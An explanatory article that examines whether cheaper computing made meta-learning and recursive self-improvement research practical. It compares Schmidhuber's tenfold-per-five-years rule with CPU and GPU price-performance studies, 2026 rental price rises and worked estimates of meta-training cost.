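# Falling computing costs and the feasibility of meta-learning and recursive self-improvement research

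## What meta-learning is, and the claim that cheap computing made it practical

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves how it learns, not only its performance on one task. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself, including the way it makes later improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, traces recursive self-improvement to informal remarks by I. J. Good in 1965 and describes his own 1987 diploma thesis as the first concrete design. Computing cost far more in 1987 than it does now, and a common account of the field is that the ideas came early but were impractical until computing became cheap.

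### A network with one weight

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Ordinary training changes the weights step by step so that the network's outputs move closer to the right answers. The smallest possible network has a single weight *w*, which it multiplies by its input. Suppose that the task is to reproduce a line of unknown slope *a*, and that the training input is 1. The squared error is then (*w* − *a*)², its gradient (the direction and steepness of the error as *w* changes) is 2(*w* − *a*), and the usual update rule, gradient descent, is

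*w* ← *w* − α · 2(*w* − *a*).

The learning rate α sets the size of each step. Each step multiplies the remaining distance *w* − *a* by (1 − 2α). With a slope of 3 and a starting weight of 0, five steps bring the weight to about 2.02 if α = 0.1 and to 2.999 if α = 0.4. If α = 1.1, every step moves the weight further from 3.

These five steps are an inner loop, in which one learner trains on one task with the current learning rule. An outer loop changes the rule according to how well the inner loops went. It might draw many different slopes, run five steps on each, and adjust α to reduce the average final error. From a starting weight *w*₀, the error after five steps is (*w*₀ − *a*)²(1 − 2α)¹⁰. Its derivative with respect to α is −20(*w*₀ − *a*)²(1 − 2α)⁹. Researchers call this a meta-gradient, meaning the gradient of a learner's later performance with respect to the parameters of its learning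 rule. At α = 0.1 the derivative is negative, so the outer loop raises α towards 0.5, where one step solves every task in the family.

Running the outer loop, or meta-training, takes much more computation than ordinary training. Trying 1,000 versions of the rule on 20 slopes each means running 20,000 inner loops to produce one learning rate. The learned rule may also work badly on tasks unlike those in its meta-training. How well it works on such tasks is called meta-generalization. For example, if the training input is 2 instead of 1, each step multiplies the distance from the answer by 1 − 8α. At α = 0.5 that is −3, so the rule that was perfect for an input of 1 now triples the distance at every step.

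### Three senses of the word

The outer loop in the example only tuned a setting. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, does not count this as "true" metalearning, nor does he count transfer learning, in which a network trained on one set of images learns another set faster. Other researchers use the word more broadly. Clune (2019), then a computer scientist at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, notes in *AI-GAs* that people often apply it to architecture search, where the outer loop looks for a better wiring of the network, because that also makes the network a better learner.

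A more ambitious approach is to have the outer loop learn the whole update rule. In the example, a second small network could replace "minus α times the gradient". It would take in the gradient, perhaps with a record of earlier gradients, and output the change in *w*, and the outer loop would train its weights. The resulting rule need not resemble gradient descent. It is a learned learning algorithm, and researchers call it a learned optimizer when it computes the weight updates of other networks in place of a hand-designed rule such as Adam.

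Clune sorts the meta-learning work of the late 2010s into two approaches. The first, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), keeps gradient descent as the learning rule and learns starting weights from which a few steps are enough for any task in a given family. The other approach trains a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back in as input, until its changing activations carry out a learning procedure while its weights stay fixed. Either approach can in theory express any learning algorithm. By the time of Clune's essay, recurrent networks had learned to balance exploration against exploitation on simple reinforcement-learning tasks.

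In all of these, a person writes the outer loop and it never changes. Schmidhuber reserves the term true metalearning for systems whose initial learning algorithm is a program in a universal programming language, with instructions that can rewrite any of the code. A surrounding framework keeps only "useful" modifications, and he tests usefulness in his own designs by later reward or, in the Gödel machine of 2003, by formal proof. In the example, the weight, the rule that changes the weight and the procedure that changes the rule would all be in one program that the system could rewrite, which is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Evidence about one of the three senses does not apply to the others. For example, cheap machines could have made tuning learning rates routine without bringing self-rewriting programs any closer.

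### The claim about cheap computing

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware price, usually adjusted for inflation. A compute budget is the total work used in an experiment, so it depends on both price-performance and spending. MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, estimates in its 2026 post *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* that training a current language model takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. A modern AI chip rented at $1.50 an hour and running at 40% of its peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s delivers roughly 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, the training costs about $105 million.

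Schmidhuber wrote in 2020 that his experiments with self-modifying programs, which he had worked on since 1994, went well although compute in the 1990s was "100,000 times more expensive than today". This is his best-known remark on the subject, but taken alone it doesn't show that the method had to wait for cheap hardware. He comes nearer to that claim in *Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2019), a history of his group's work around 1990. He says there that the group's early-2000s results on language "took a while to sink in", and that compute had to become 1,000 times cheaper before Google and Facebook built translation systems on the same type of network in 2016–17. He also calls the computers of the early 1990s about a million times slower per dollar than present ones.

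In an interview with the consultancy BCG, Schmidhuber gave a rule of thumb that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years and has done so since Konrad Zuse's machine of 1941. Malinga (2022), in *Computational evolution leads to smarter AI*, reports that he repeated the rule in a keynote on self-improving AI in Riyadh. At that rate, computing gets 1,000 times cheaper in 15 years, 100,000 times cheaper in 25 and a million times cheaper in 30. These match his three figures for gaps of about those lengths, so the figures look like the rule applied to dates rather than three separate measurements. If the rule doesn't fit the recorded prices, none of the three figures will either.

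The general form of the argument comes from the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods which can use more computation eventually win by a wide margin, and that the "ultimate reason" is the exponential fall in the cost of computation. He says researchers plan as if their computing power were constant, so they build in human knowledge, which helps for a while before progress stalls. Over slightly longer than a typical project, much more computation becomes available, which favours search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he concludes that people should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover structure for themselves. He does not say that computation alone was enough, and writes that in speech recognition massive computation became available "and a means was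 found to put it to good use".

Clune applies the same reasoning to meta-learning. He proposes AI-generating algorithms, which would learn the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments together, and he expects them to win partly because they can easily use whatever computation becomes available. Architecture search is expensive, he grants, but so was training deep networks in 2010. He is less optimistic about learning the learning algorithm, where he names computation, memory and the difficulty of the optimization as the main hurdles. Falling prices ease the first two but do not obviously make the optimization easier. He writes that there had been very little research on how to generate good training environments.

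MIT FutureTech gives the newest and boldest version of the claim, under the heading "We had the ideas, but not the compute". It estimates that training a modern language model on ENIAC, the American machine of 1946, would have cost about 9 × 10²¹ present-day dollars, some 70 million times the world's yearly output. Training it on the largest supercomputer of 2012 would have cost about $12 billion. (The post calls the fall between those two dates "719 trillion-fold", but its own dollar figures give about 750 billion.) The calculation shows convincingly that nobody could have afforded to train a modern model in 1946. It doesn't show that the ideas were in place, because it sets aside the need for new algorithms and data. As evidence that they were, the post cites Claude Shannon's statistical prediction of text in 1948, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 and early versions of backpropagation.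 It adds that the missing ideas would probably have come sooner if researchers had had better machines to try them on. All of this concerns language models, and extending the claim to meta-learning requires separate evidence.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), which points to the convolutional network, the standard tool for recognizing images. Its designers built in the fact that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the frame, and a network that had to learn this from data would need many orders of magnitude more computation. Engineers still choose the architecture, the training regime and the labels. Brooks argues that human ingenuity has shifted to these choices, and that an honest account would count all the human effort involved.

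Meta-learning is a good test of this dispute because it aims to automate the choices on Brooks's list. Clune can point to architecture searches that had already beaten human designs on ImageNet, a highly competitive image-recognition benchmark. But he also concedes that meta-learning shifts the researcher's work from designing learning algorithms to designing environments, which is close to what Brooks had said.

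### Four causes under one name

"Cheap compute" can mean several things, and a simple product separates most of them:

*E* = *S* × *P* × *A*.

Here *S* is spending, *P* is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, or how much one FLOP achieves with the current method compared with a reference method. *S* × *P* is the compute budget, and *E* is the effective compute behind a result. A rise in *S*, *P* or *A* makes an experiment feel affordable.

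Only *P* depends on hardware prices, and it also depends on which chips and number formats a method can use. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that price-performance doubles about every two years for the graphics processors (GPUs) used in machine learning, with a further gain of up to tenfold from chips that support coarser number formats. Only methods that tolerate coarse arithmetic get that further gain. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) attributes much of the long delay in deep learning's success to ordinary processors, which were badly suited to multiplying matrices. According to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), the move to GPUs made deep learning 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. A program that rewrites its own instructions may gain much less from such chips than a neural network does.

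Spending on computation has risen even as its price has fallen. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) finds that the computation used to train milestone systems doubled every 17 to 29 months before the deep-learning era, roughly in step with Moore's law, and every 4 to 9 months after about 2010. If computation doubles every six months while price-performance doubles every two years, computation grows fourfold in a year, and cheaper computing accounts for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 2.8 has to come from more spending or longer runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and 2025, after inflation. Such spending makes an experiment possible for a few companies but leaves it as impractical as before for a university laboratory, which was another of Brooks's complaints.

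*A* rises as software and methods become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress both as the fall in computation needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability for a fixed amount of computation.

New ideas do not fit into the product so neatly. In the one-weight example, finding α = 0.5 faster is a gain in efficiency, but replacing α with a trainable network is a new idea, because no amount of tuning α would have led to it. In practice the two are hard to separate, and how much an idea helps can also depend on the computing budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as the computing budget grows. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, to the Transformer, the architecture of current language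 models. The other is a better balance between model size and data. Both changes would have helped much less at a 1990s budget.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) treats hardware as necessary for deep learning but not enough on its own. It calls the hardware story "obviously an incomplete explanation" of the field's late success, but describes cheap computation and data as "certainly a key condition". MIT FutureTech likewise considers ideas, data, hardware efficiency and money all necessary, and identifies hardware efficiency as the constraint that held progress back for most of the past 70 years.

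Two experiments could help show whether cheap computation or new methods explain the progress in meta-learning. The first is to run an early method unchanged on a modern machine. If cheap computation was sufficient, the method should come close to modern results, but if new methods were mainly responsible, it should level off however long it runs. The second is to run a modern method on an early compute budget. It should fail if cheap computation was necessary, but still do something useful if new methods were mainly responsible. If a method's advantage grows with scale, these tests would be inconclusive because both runs would do poorly, and it would make little sense to divide the progress into percentages due to hardware and ideas.

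A large budget can also make up for high computing prices, up to a point. At Schmidhuber's factor of 100,000, an experiment that uses $10 of computing today would have cost $1 million in the mid-1990s, which a large company could have paid. One that uses $10,000 today would have cost $1 billion. Cheap hardware may therefore have been necessary only for experiments much larger than the small demonstrations that Schmidhuber says worked in the 1990s.

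## Price records: what a dollar of computing has bought since the 1990s

Economists and AI researchers have collected the prices and speeds of machines, and most of their records show the cost of computing falling more slowly than Schmidhuber's rule of tenfold every five years. For neural networks, the switch from ordinary processors to graphics chips makes up some of the difference.

### How to build a price-performance series

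To build a price record, an analyst lists machines with their release dates, speeds and prices, converts the prices into one year's dollars, and divides speed by price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, divides a chip's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its purchase price in 2024 dollars. It leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. It adjusts for inflation with the US consumer price index, a choice its compilers debated at some length. Although the index does not track the prices of AI equipment, it reflects what else a buyer could have bought with the money, which is what matters to a laboratory deciding whether it can afford an experiment.

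The next step is to fit an exponential curve, which means drawing a straight line through the logarithms:

ln *P* = *a* + *bt*

Here *P* is speed per dollar and *t* is the year. The slope *b* gives a yearly growth rate of e^*b* − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2 / *b*. A tenfold gain takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, doublings, so Schmidhuber's tenfold gain every five years implies a doubling every 1.5 years, or growth of about 58% a year.

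A 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, compares two Nvidia chips. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much speed. That is about 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. The tenfold rule would have given a 63-fold gain. A comparison of two chips depends heavily on which two the analyst picks, so the main studies fit a line through dozens or hundreds of chips.

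### Ordinary processors before 2006

In 1995 a researcher would normally have trained a neural network on an ordinary processor (CPU). In the economist William Nordhaus's 2001 long-run history of computing, the instructions per second that a dollar buys double every 1.6 years. This is a tenfold gain every 5.3 years, close to Schmidhuber's rule. The 1.6-year figure comes from a survey of earlier work in a 2022 Epoch AI study, which gives one rate for Nordhaus's whole series and no separate rate for the 1990s.

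Instructions are a poor measure of neural-network training, however, because training is mostly floating-point arithmetic. The same survey includes a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in which instructions per dollar doubled every 1.7 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 2.3 years. The research group AI Impacts found in 2019 that CPU price-performance had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, which is also a doubling every 2.3 years.

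Schmidhuber's rule, a tenfold gain every five years starting in 1941, implies a 10¹⁶-fold gain over 80 years. The AI Impacts rate implies a gain of about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, which is 400,000 times smaller. MIT FutureTech's estimates of the cost of training a modern model on ENIAC and on current chips are closer to Schmidhuber's rule, as they imply a tenfold fall every 5.7 years. However, that calculation compares a vacuum-tube machine with a chip designed for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, so it includes all the gains from specialization.

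### Graphics processors since 2006

In a 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two datasets covering 470 GPU models that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Across all 470, 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). Epoch AI also collected the GPUs that researchers named in 75 papers on milestone AI systems and found prices for 26 of those GPUs. Their doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wider interval (1.54 to 3.13) because the sample was so small. For the top GPUs, meaning those with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52).

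Epoch AI's preferred estimate of the doubling time is about 2.5 years, and it considers anything below 2 or above 3 implausible. It doubts the faster rate for machine-learning GPUs because laboratories may have spent more on better chips as the field grew, which would make the trend steeper even if hardware improved no faster. An earlier series by the Median Group had a doubling time of 1.5 years, as the tenfold rule requires. Epoch AI found problems in that group's estimates, and the group has since corrected them.

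In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech studied a narrower range of hardware, 102 datacenter chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They argue that these chips dominate AI work and that a broad sample gives too much weight to hardware few people use. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62% a year, but launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 40.8% a year, doubling every 2.0 years. In 32-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar grew by 31.3% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. The per-dollar analysis leaves out about a third of the chips because their launch prices were not available. The prices are also not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year would raise the 16-bit growth in speed per dollar to about 44% a year.

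The 16-bit series looks steadier than it is. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores, which are circuits for multiplying small matrices, in 2017. These changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold, and the fitted line spreads that jump over 18 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at the same rate, since many of the gains came from measures that chip designers cannot repeat for long.

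Both studies count each model of chip once, however many units the maker sold. Epoch AI took a different approach in 2026 and calculated what buyers as a group received for their money:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 AI chips in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. By this measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, because buyers kept purchasing the same generation of Nvidia chips at nearly the same price. It then rose to roughly 100% a year as they moved to the next generation, Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell chips accounted for almost 80% of spending. The data are limited evidence of a trend because they cover only twelve quarters and one change of generation. The growth rate could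 easily drop if the next generation arrives late or sells at a higher price.

### Memory

Clune named both memory and computation among the main hurdles to learning a learning algorithm, and the amount of memory a dollar buys has grown much more slowly than the amount of computation. Del Sozzo and colleagues divided the memory attached to each Nvidia chip by the price of the whole product. Capacity per dollar grew by 9.0% a year, doubling about every eight years. Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and chip, grew by 7.8% a year per dollar, doubling about every nine years.

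Over the 18 years from 2007 to 2025, growth at these rates gives about 470 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar, but only about 4.7 times as much memory and 3.9 times as much bandwidth. The cost of an experiment limited mainly by arithmetic has therefore fallen far more than the cost of one that must store or move a lot of data. These figures are based on the price of a whole GPU, including the processor and Nvidia's profit, so they show what a laboratory gets when it buys a GPU but do not isolate the price of memory chips.

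In 2016 Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory, which sits very close to the processor, for data-centre chips. It made memory considerably faster, but the chips that use it also cost more, so the trends per dollar are almost the same with and without it.

### Testing the tenfold rule

The table shows the gain that each series' doubling time implies over 25 years, the gap Schmidhuber had in mind when he compared the 1990s with 2020. The gains are rounded.

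| Series | Period of the data | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | Gain over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's rule | since 1941 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 100,000 |
| CPUs, instructions (Nordhaus) | to 2001 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 50,000 |
| CPUs, FLOP/s (AI Impacts) | since 1940 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 1,800 |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.07 | 6.9 | 4,300 |
| All GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 | 8.2 | 1,100 |
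| Top GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.95 | 9.8 | 360 |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 5,200 |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 900 |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 21,000 |

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences over 25 years. The interval for machine-learning GPUs, 1.54 to 3.13 years, corresponds to a gain of anywhere from 250-fold to 77,000-fold. Even so, the rule's doubling time of 1.5 years lies just outside that interval, and well outside the intervals for all GPUs and for top GPUs. It is equivalent to 58% a year, which does fall within the spending-weighted series' interval of 36% to 66%, but that series covers only three years, too short a period to support a claim about 25 years.

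If price-performance had doubled every 2.07 years throughout, the gain between the early 2000s and 2016–17 would be about 150-fold instead of Schmidhuber's 1,000-fold. The gain since the mid-1990s would be 4,300-fold instead of his 100,000-fold, and the gain since around 1990 would be about 23,000-fold instead of his million-fold.

Schmidhuber's own estimates of the rate have also fallen over time. *2006*, an essay on 75 years of AI (Schmidhuber, 2006), said that hardware was getting roughly 1,000 times faster per euro every decade and extrapolated that computers would be at least a million times faster by 2031. It also attributed much of the practical progress of the 1990s and 2000s to better hardware, with few, if any, fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs. Schmidhuber (2012) gave a range of 100 to 1,000 times per decade, and his present rule is the bottom of that range, 100 times. At the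 rate for machine-learning GPUs, the gain over ten years is about 28 times.

Still, 4,300 should not simply replace his 100,000, because a researcher in 1995 had no GPU to which a GPU trend could apply. The GPU studies begin in 2006 because earlier GPUs were built to draw images, not for general computing, and most of their data sheets give no FLOP/s figure. Nvidia's CUDA software, which let programmers use GPUs for other work, appeared only in 2007. Epoch AI had a few entries from before 2006 but left them out because it could not verify them.

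A better estimate uses a CPU rate for the early years and a GPU rate for the later ones. From 1995 to 2006, doubling times of 1.6 to 2.3 years multiply the computing a dollar buys by 27 to 117. From 2006 to 2020, doubling times of 2.07 to 2.95 years multiply it by another 27 to 109. The combined gain is between about 700 and 13,000 times. This excludes the initial 5- to 15-fold speed-up that *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* attributes to the move from CPUs to GPUs. If a graphics card cost about as much as the processor whose work it took over, including that speed-up brings the total gain for a neural network to between about 4,000 and 190,000 times. Lower-precision number formats could add more.

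For neural networks, 100,000 is therefore a high but possible estimate. Schmidhuber's remark was about self-modifying programs, which are harder to run efficiently on a GPU because it applies the same instruction to thousands of numbers at once. Unless someone recasts such a program to suit a GPU, it benefits only from CPU gains. At the AI Impacts rate, these come to about 1,800-fold in 25 years, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that CPU progress has slowed.

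The early experiments look more feasible if the factor is smaller. With a factor of 4,300, an experiment that uses $10 of computing today would have cost $43,000 in the mid-1990s, a large but conceivable sum for a university group. One that uses $10,000 today would have cost $43 million rather than $1 billion. High prices would still have ruled out large experiments for nearly everyone, but they explain less well why researchers did not run more small ones.

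### Why the series differ

Some of the spread in estimates comes from differences in numerical precision. A 2019 study by Asya Bergal, which Epoch AI cites, found doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit, and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. The last figure rests on only nine data points. Epoch AI found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic in its own dataset. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a clear difference, partly because they count Tensor Cores as the successors of a chip's general-purpose circuits, whereas Epoch AI analysed the two separately.

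Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted a much faster rate, known as Huang's law. The 2024 version compares a P100 chip from 2016 using 16-bit arithmetic with a Blackwell chip from 2024 using 4-bit arithmetic, a 1,000-fold gain in speed over eight years. The Blackwell figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed if at least half of the numbers in each small group are zero. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits and removing the gain from sparsity leaves an increase of about 130-fold. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the law is a poor guide to the future because bit widths cannot keep falling. To adjust for bit width, Epoch AI's spending-weighted series multiplies every chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second gets the same score in both modes.

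All of these series use peak speeds from data sheets, which real programs seldom reach. For Nvidia's chips, the peak assumes a clock speed that the chip can hold only briefly before overheating. The growth rates would not change if programs always ran at the same fraction of the peak. But that fraction has probably fallen over time for programs that move a lot of data, because 16-bit speed has grown by 32.5% a year relative to memory bandwidth, so the published rates are too high for those programs.

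Finally, a chip's price depends on who is buying. In the 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, while Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times as much and Nvidia's own GB300 2.3 times. But Epoch AI prices the Google and Amazon chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes its considerable profit margin. A university that rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, so averages that include the Google and Amazon chips reflect the cost of computing to those companies better than the cost to an outside researcher.

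### Rents and memory prices in 2026

Many researchers and small companies rent GPUs by the hour instead of buying them. Rental prices depend on chip scarcity as well as manufacturing costs, so they can rise while the hardware improves, as they did in 2026.

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for this price index. It also sells market data and arranges some rentals, so it has a financial interest in the market, but other sources also show prices rising. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported in April 2026 that renting a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. The cloud company CoreWeave had raised its prices by more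 than 20% and wanted smaller customers to sign contracts for at least three years, up from one.

The increases continued into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from the data provider Ornn. Since January, rental prices had risen by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. A dollar bought 26% less computing on an H100 and 62% less on an H200 than in January.

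The level of rental prices is less certain than their direction, because most large rentals are private contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Both are well above the $1.50 an hour MIT FutureTech used to estimate the cost of training a current language model. At $2.74, the same training run would cost about $192 million instead of $105 million.

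Advertised prices rose as well. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found that the cloud provider Runpod raised its H100 rate from $3.29 to $3.99 an hour between August and October, and that Amazon's rate for prepaid blocks of time rose from $5.19 to $5.97. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price fell only for GPUs from before 2020, from $1.77 to $1.06. It rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for newer ones. The last increase probably overstates the rise for any one chip, because better models were added to the listings over the period.

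Memory became scarce at the same time. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026 contract prices for LPDDR5 and DDR5, two common types of memory chip, were on course to reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels, respectively. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud operators delayed or cancelled new installations, which made GPUs scarcer. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that TrendForce, a market research firm, expects memory to stay in short supply through 2027. It also reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in 2026. The card had not changed, so its performance per dollar had fallen by almost half.

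The price of renting current chips has thus stopped falling and started to rise. This looks like the result of a shortage rather than an end to progress in chip design. Demand from AI companies has grown faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Rents could drop again once more chips arrive. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year is based on purchase prices up to the end of 2025, so it is a bad guide to what a small laboratory has experienced since.

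### The price of a fixed level of model performance

People who use language models without training them have seen a much steeper fall in price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, studied what it costs to run a model through a benchmark. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, by the lowest price that any provider charged for them. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

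log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · score + β₂ · *t*

where they first transformed the score to allow for the fact that it cannot exceed 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the cost changes from year to year at a constant score. They restricted the main analysis to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year on benchmarks of difficult science questions, competition mathematics and programming.

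That range leaves out much of the variation. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the fall was only about half as fast. On GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, the cost fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. The programming estimate uses only 21 prices. Earlier estimates of the fall in price per token ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. One reason for the gap is that recent models write out long chains of reasoning, so a lower price per token does not reduce the price per answer by the same proportion.

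The fall in prices combines cheaper hardware, thinner profit margins and more efficient models. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis for open-weight models. Because anyone can download and run these models, competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing, so the researchers treat the difference between the price trends for closed and open models as the effect of shrinking margins. They then divided the trend for open models by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about three a year that they attribute to algorithmic progress.

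In the terms of *E* = *S* × *P* × *A*, a user sees *P* and *A* rise together and may credit cheaper chips with both. GPU price-performance grows by 30% to 40% a year, which accounts for a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4 in a yearly price fall of five to ten times. The factor of three for algorithmic progress is less certain, because it is what remained after adjusting for hardware and margins. It includes better training data, training small models on the outputs of large ones, and any error in those two estimates. If providers of open models ran at a loss to win customers, for example, some of the apparent algorithmic progress would be a subsidy. The factor covers only the running of finished models, so it does not measure how much cheaper training has become.

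Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the improvement coincided with higher spending per run. A group that builds a self-improving system on the newest model therefore pays more each year, and it gets the five- to tenfold saving only if last year's performance is good enough.

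## Cost analysis: why learning a learning algorithm is expensive

Learning a learning algorithm is expensive because each change to the learning rule requires many complete training runs. Most of that work is arithmetic, which has become much cheaper since the 1990s. Memory traffic, waiting time and noise also set limits, which cheaper arithmetic only partly relaxes. Systems that search for whole programs need even more computation, and the amount grows exponentially with the length of the program.

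### The cost of meta-training

The computing work of meta-training is a product of five factors:

*C* = *U* × *K* × *T* × *F* × *h*

*U* is the number of outer updates, *K* the number of tasks per update, *T* the number of inner steps on each task and *F* the FLOP per inner step. The overhead *h* is the computation needed to estimate an outer update, divided by the computation needed to run the inner loops once. It would be 1 if the estimate required no computation beyond running the inner loops, but in practice it is higher.

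Counting operations gives *F* for an ordinary network. For each example, computing the output takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per example. Networks that use the same weight in many places, such as convolutional networks, need more.

Training a small network with 100,000 parameters on batches of 100 examples requires 6 × 10⁷ FLOP per inner step, so an inner loop of 10,000 steps requires 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. With 100,000 outer updates and 100 tasks per update, the outer loop runs ten million inner loops, which require 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total even if *h* is 1.

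At an assumed round figure of 10⁸ FLOP/s, a 1990s workstation would have taken 100 minutes to run one inner loop and 1,900 years to run all ten million. The chip in MIT FutureTech's estimate, sustaining 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about a tenth of its peak speed, would run them all in 17 hours. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, that would cost about $46.

If neural-network computing has become 4,000 to 190,000 times cheaper since the mid-1990s, the same work would have cost about $180,000 to $9 million at that time. A large company could have paid that, but the work would have been slow. The 100 tasks in an update are independent, so 100 workstations could have shared them and finished the work in 19 years. To go faster, the company would have had to split each batch of 100 examples between machines and exchange gradients between them after every inner step.

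Smaller experiments were feasible. A run with a tenth as many outer updates, tasks and inner steps would have taken 1.9 years on one workstation, or ten weeks if the network had also been ten times smaller.

Applying the learned rule also takes computation. In the example, computing the gradient takes 600 FLOP per parameter at each step, so a rule that uses another 600 FLOP per parameter doubles the computation. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a tiny network for each parameter, with two hidden layers of four units. A much larger recurrent network runs only once for each block of weights and sets the weights of the tiny networks.

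VeLO is a large-scale example of the formula. Each outer update used 10,000 to 40,000 tasks, and meta-training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks. The total was about 4,000 TPU-months, or roughly $3 million at an assumed rental price of $1 per chip-hour. Task run times differed by more than a factor of 1,000, so Metz and colleagues sampled the fast tasks more often. They also started with short runs on small networks and lengthened the runs as meta-training went on.

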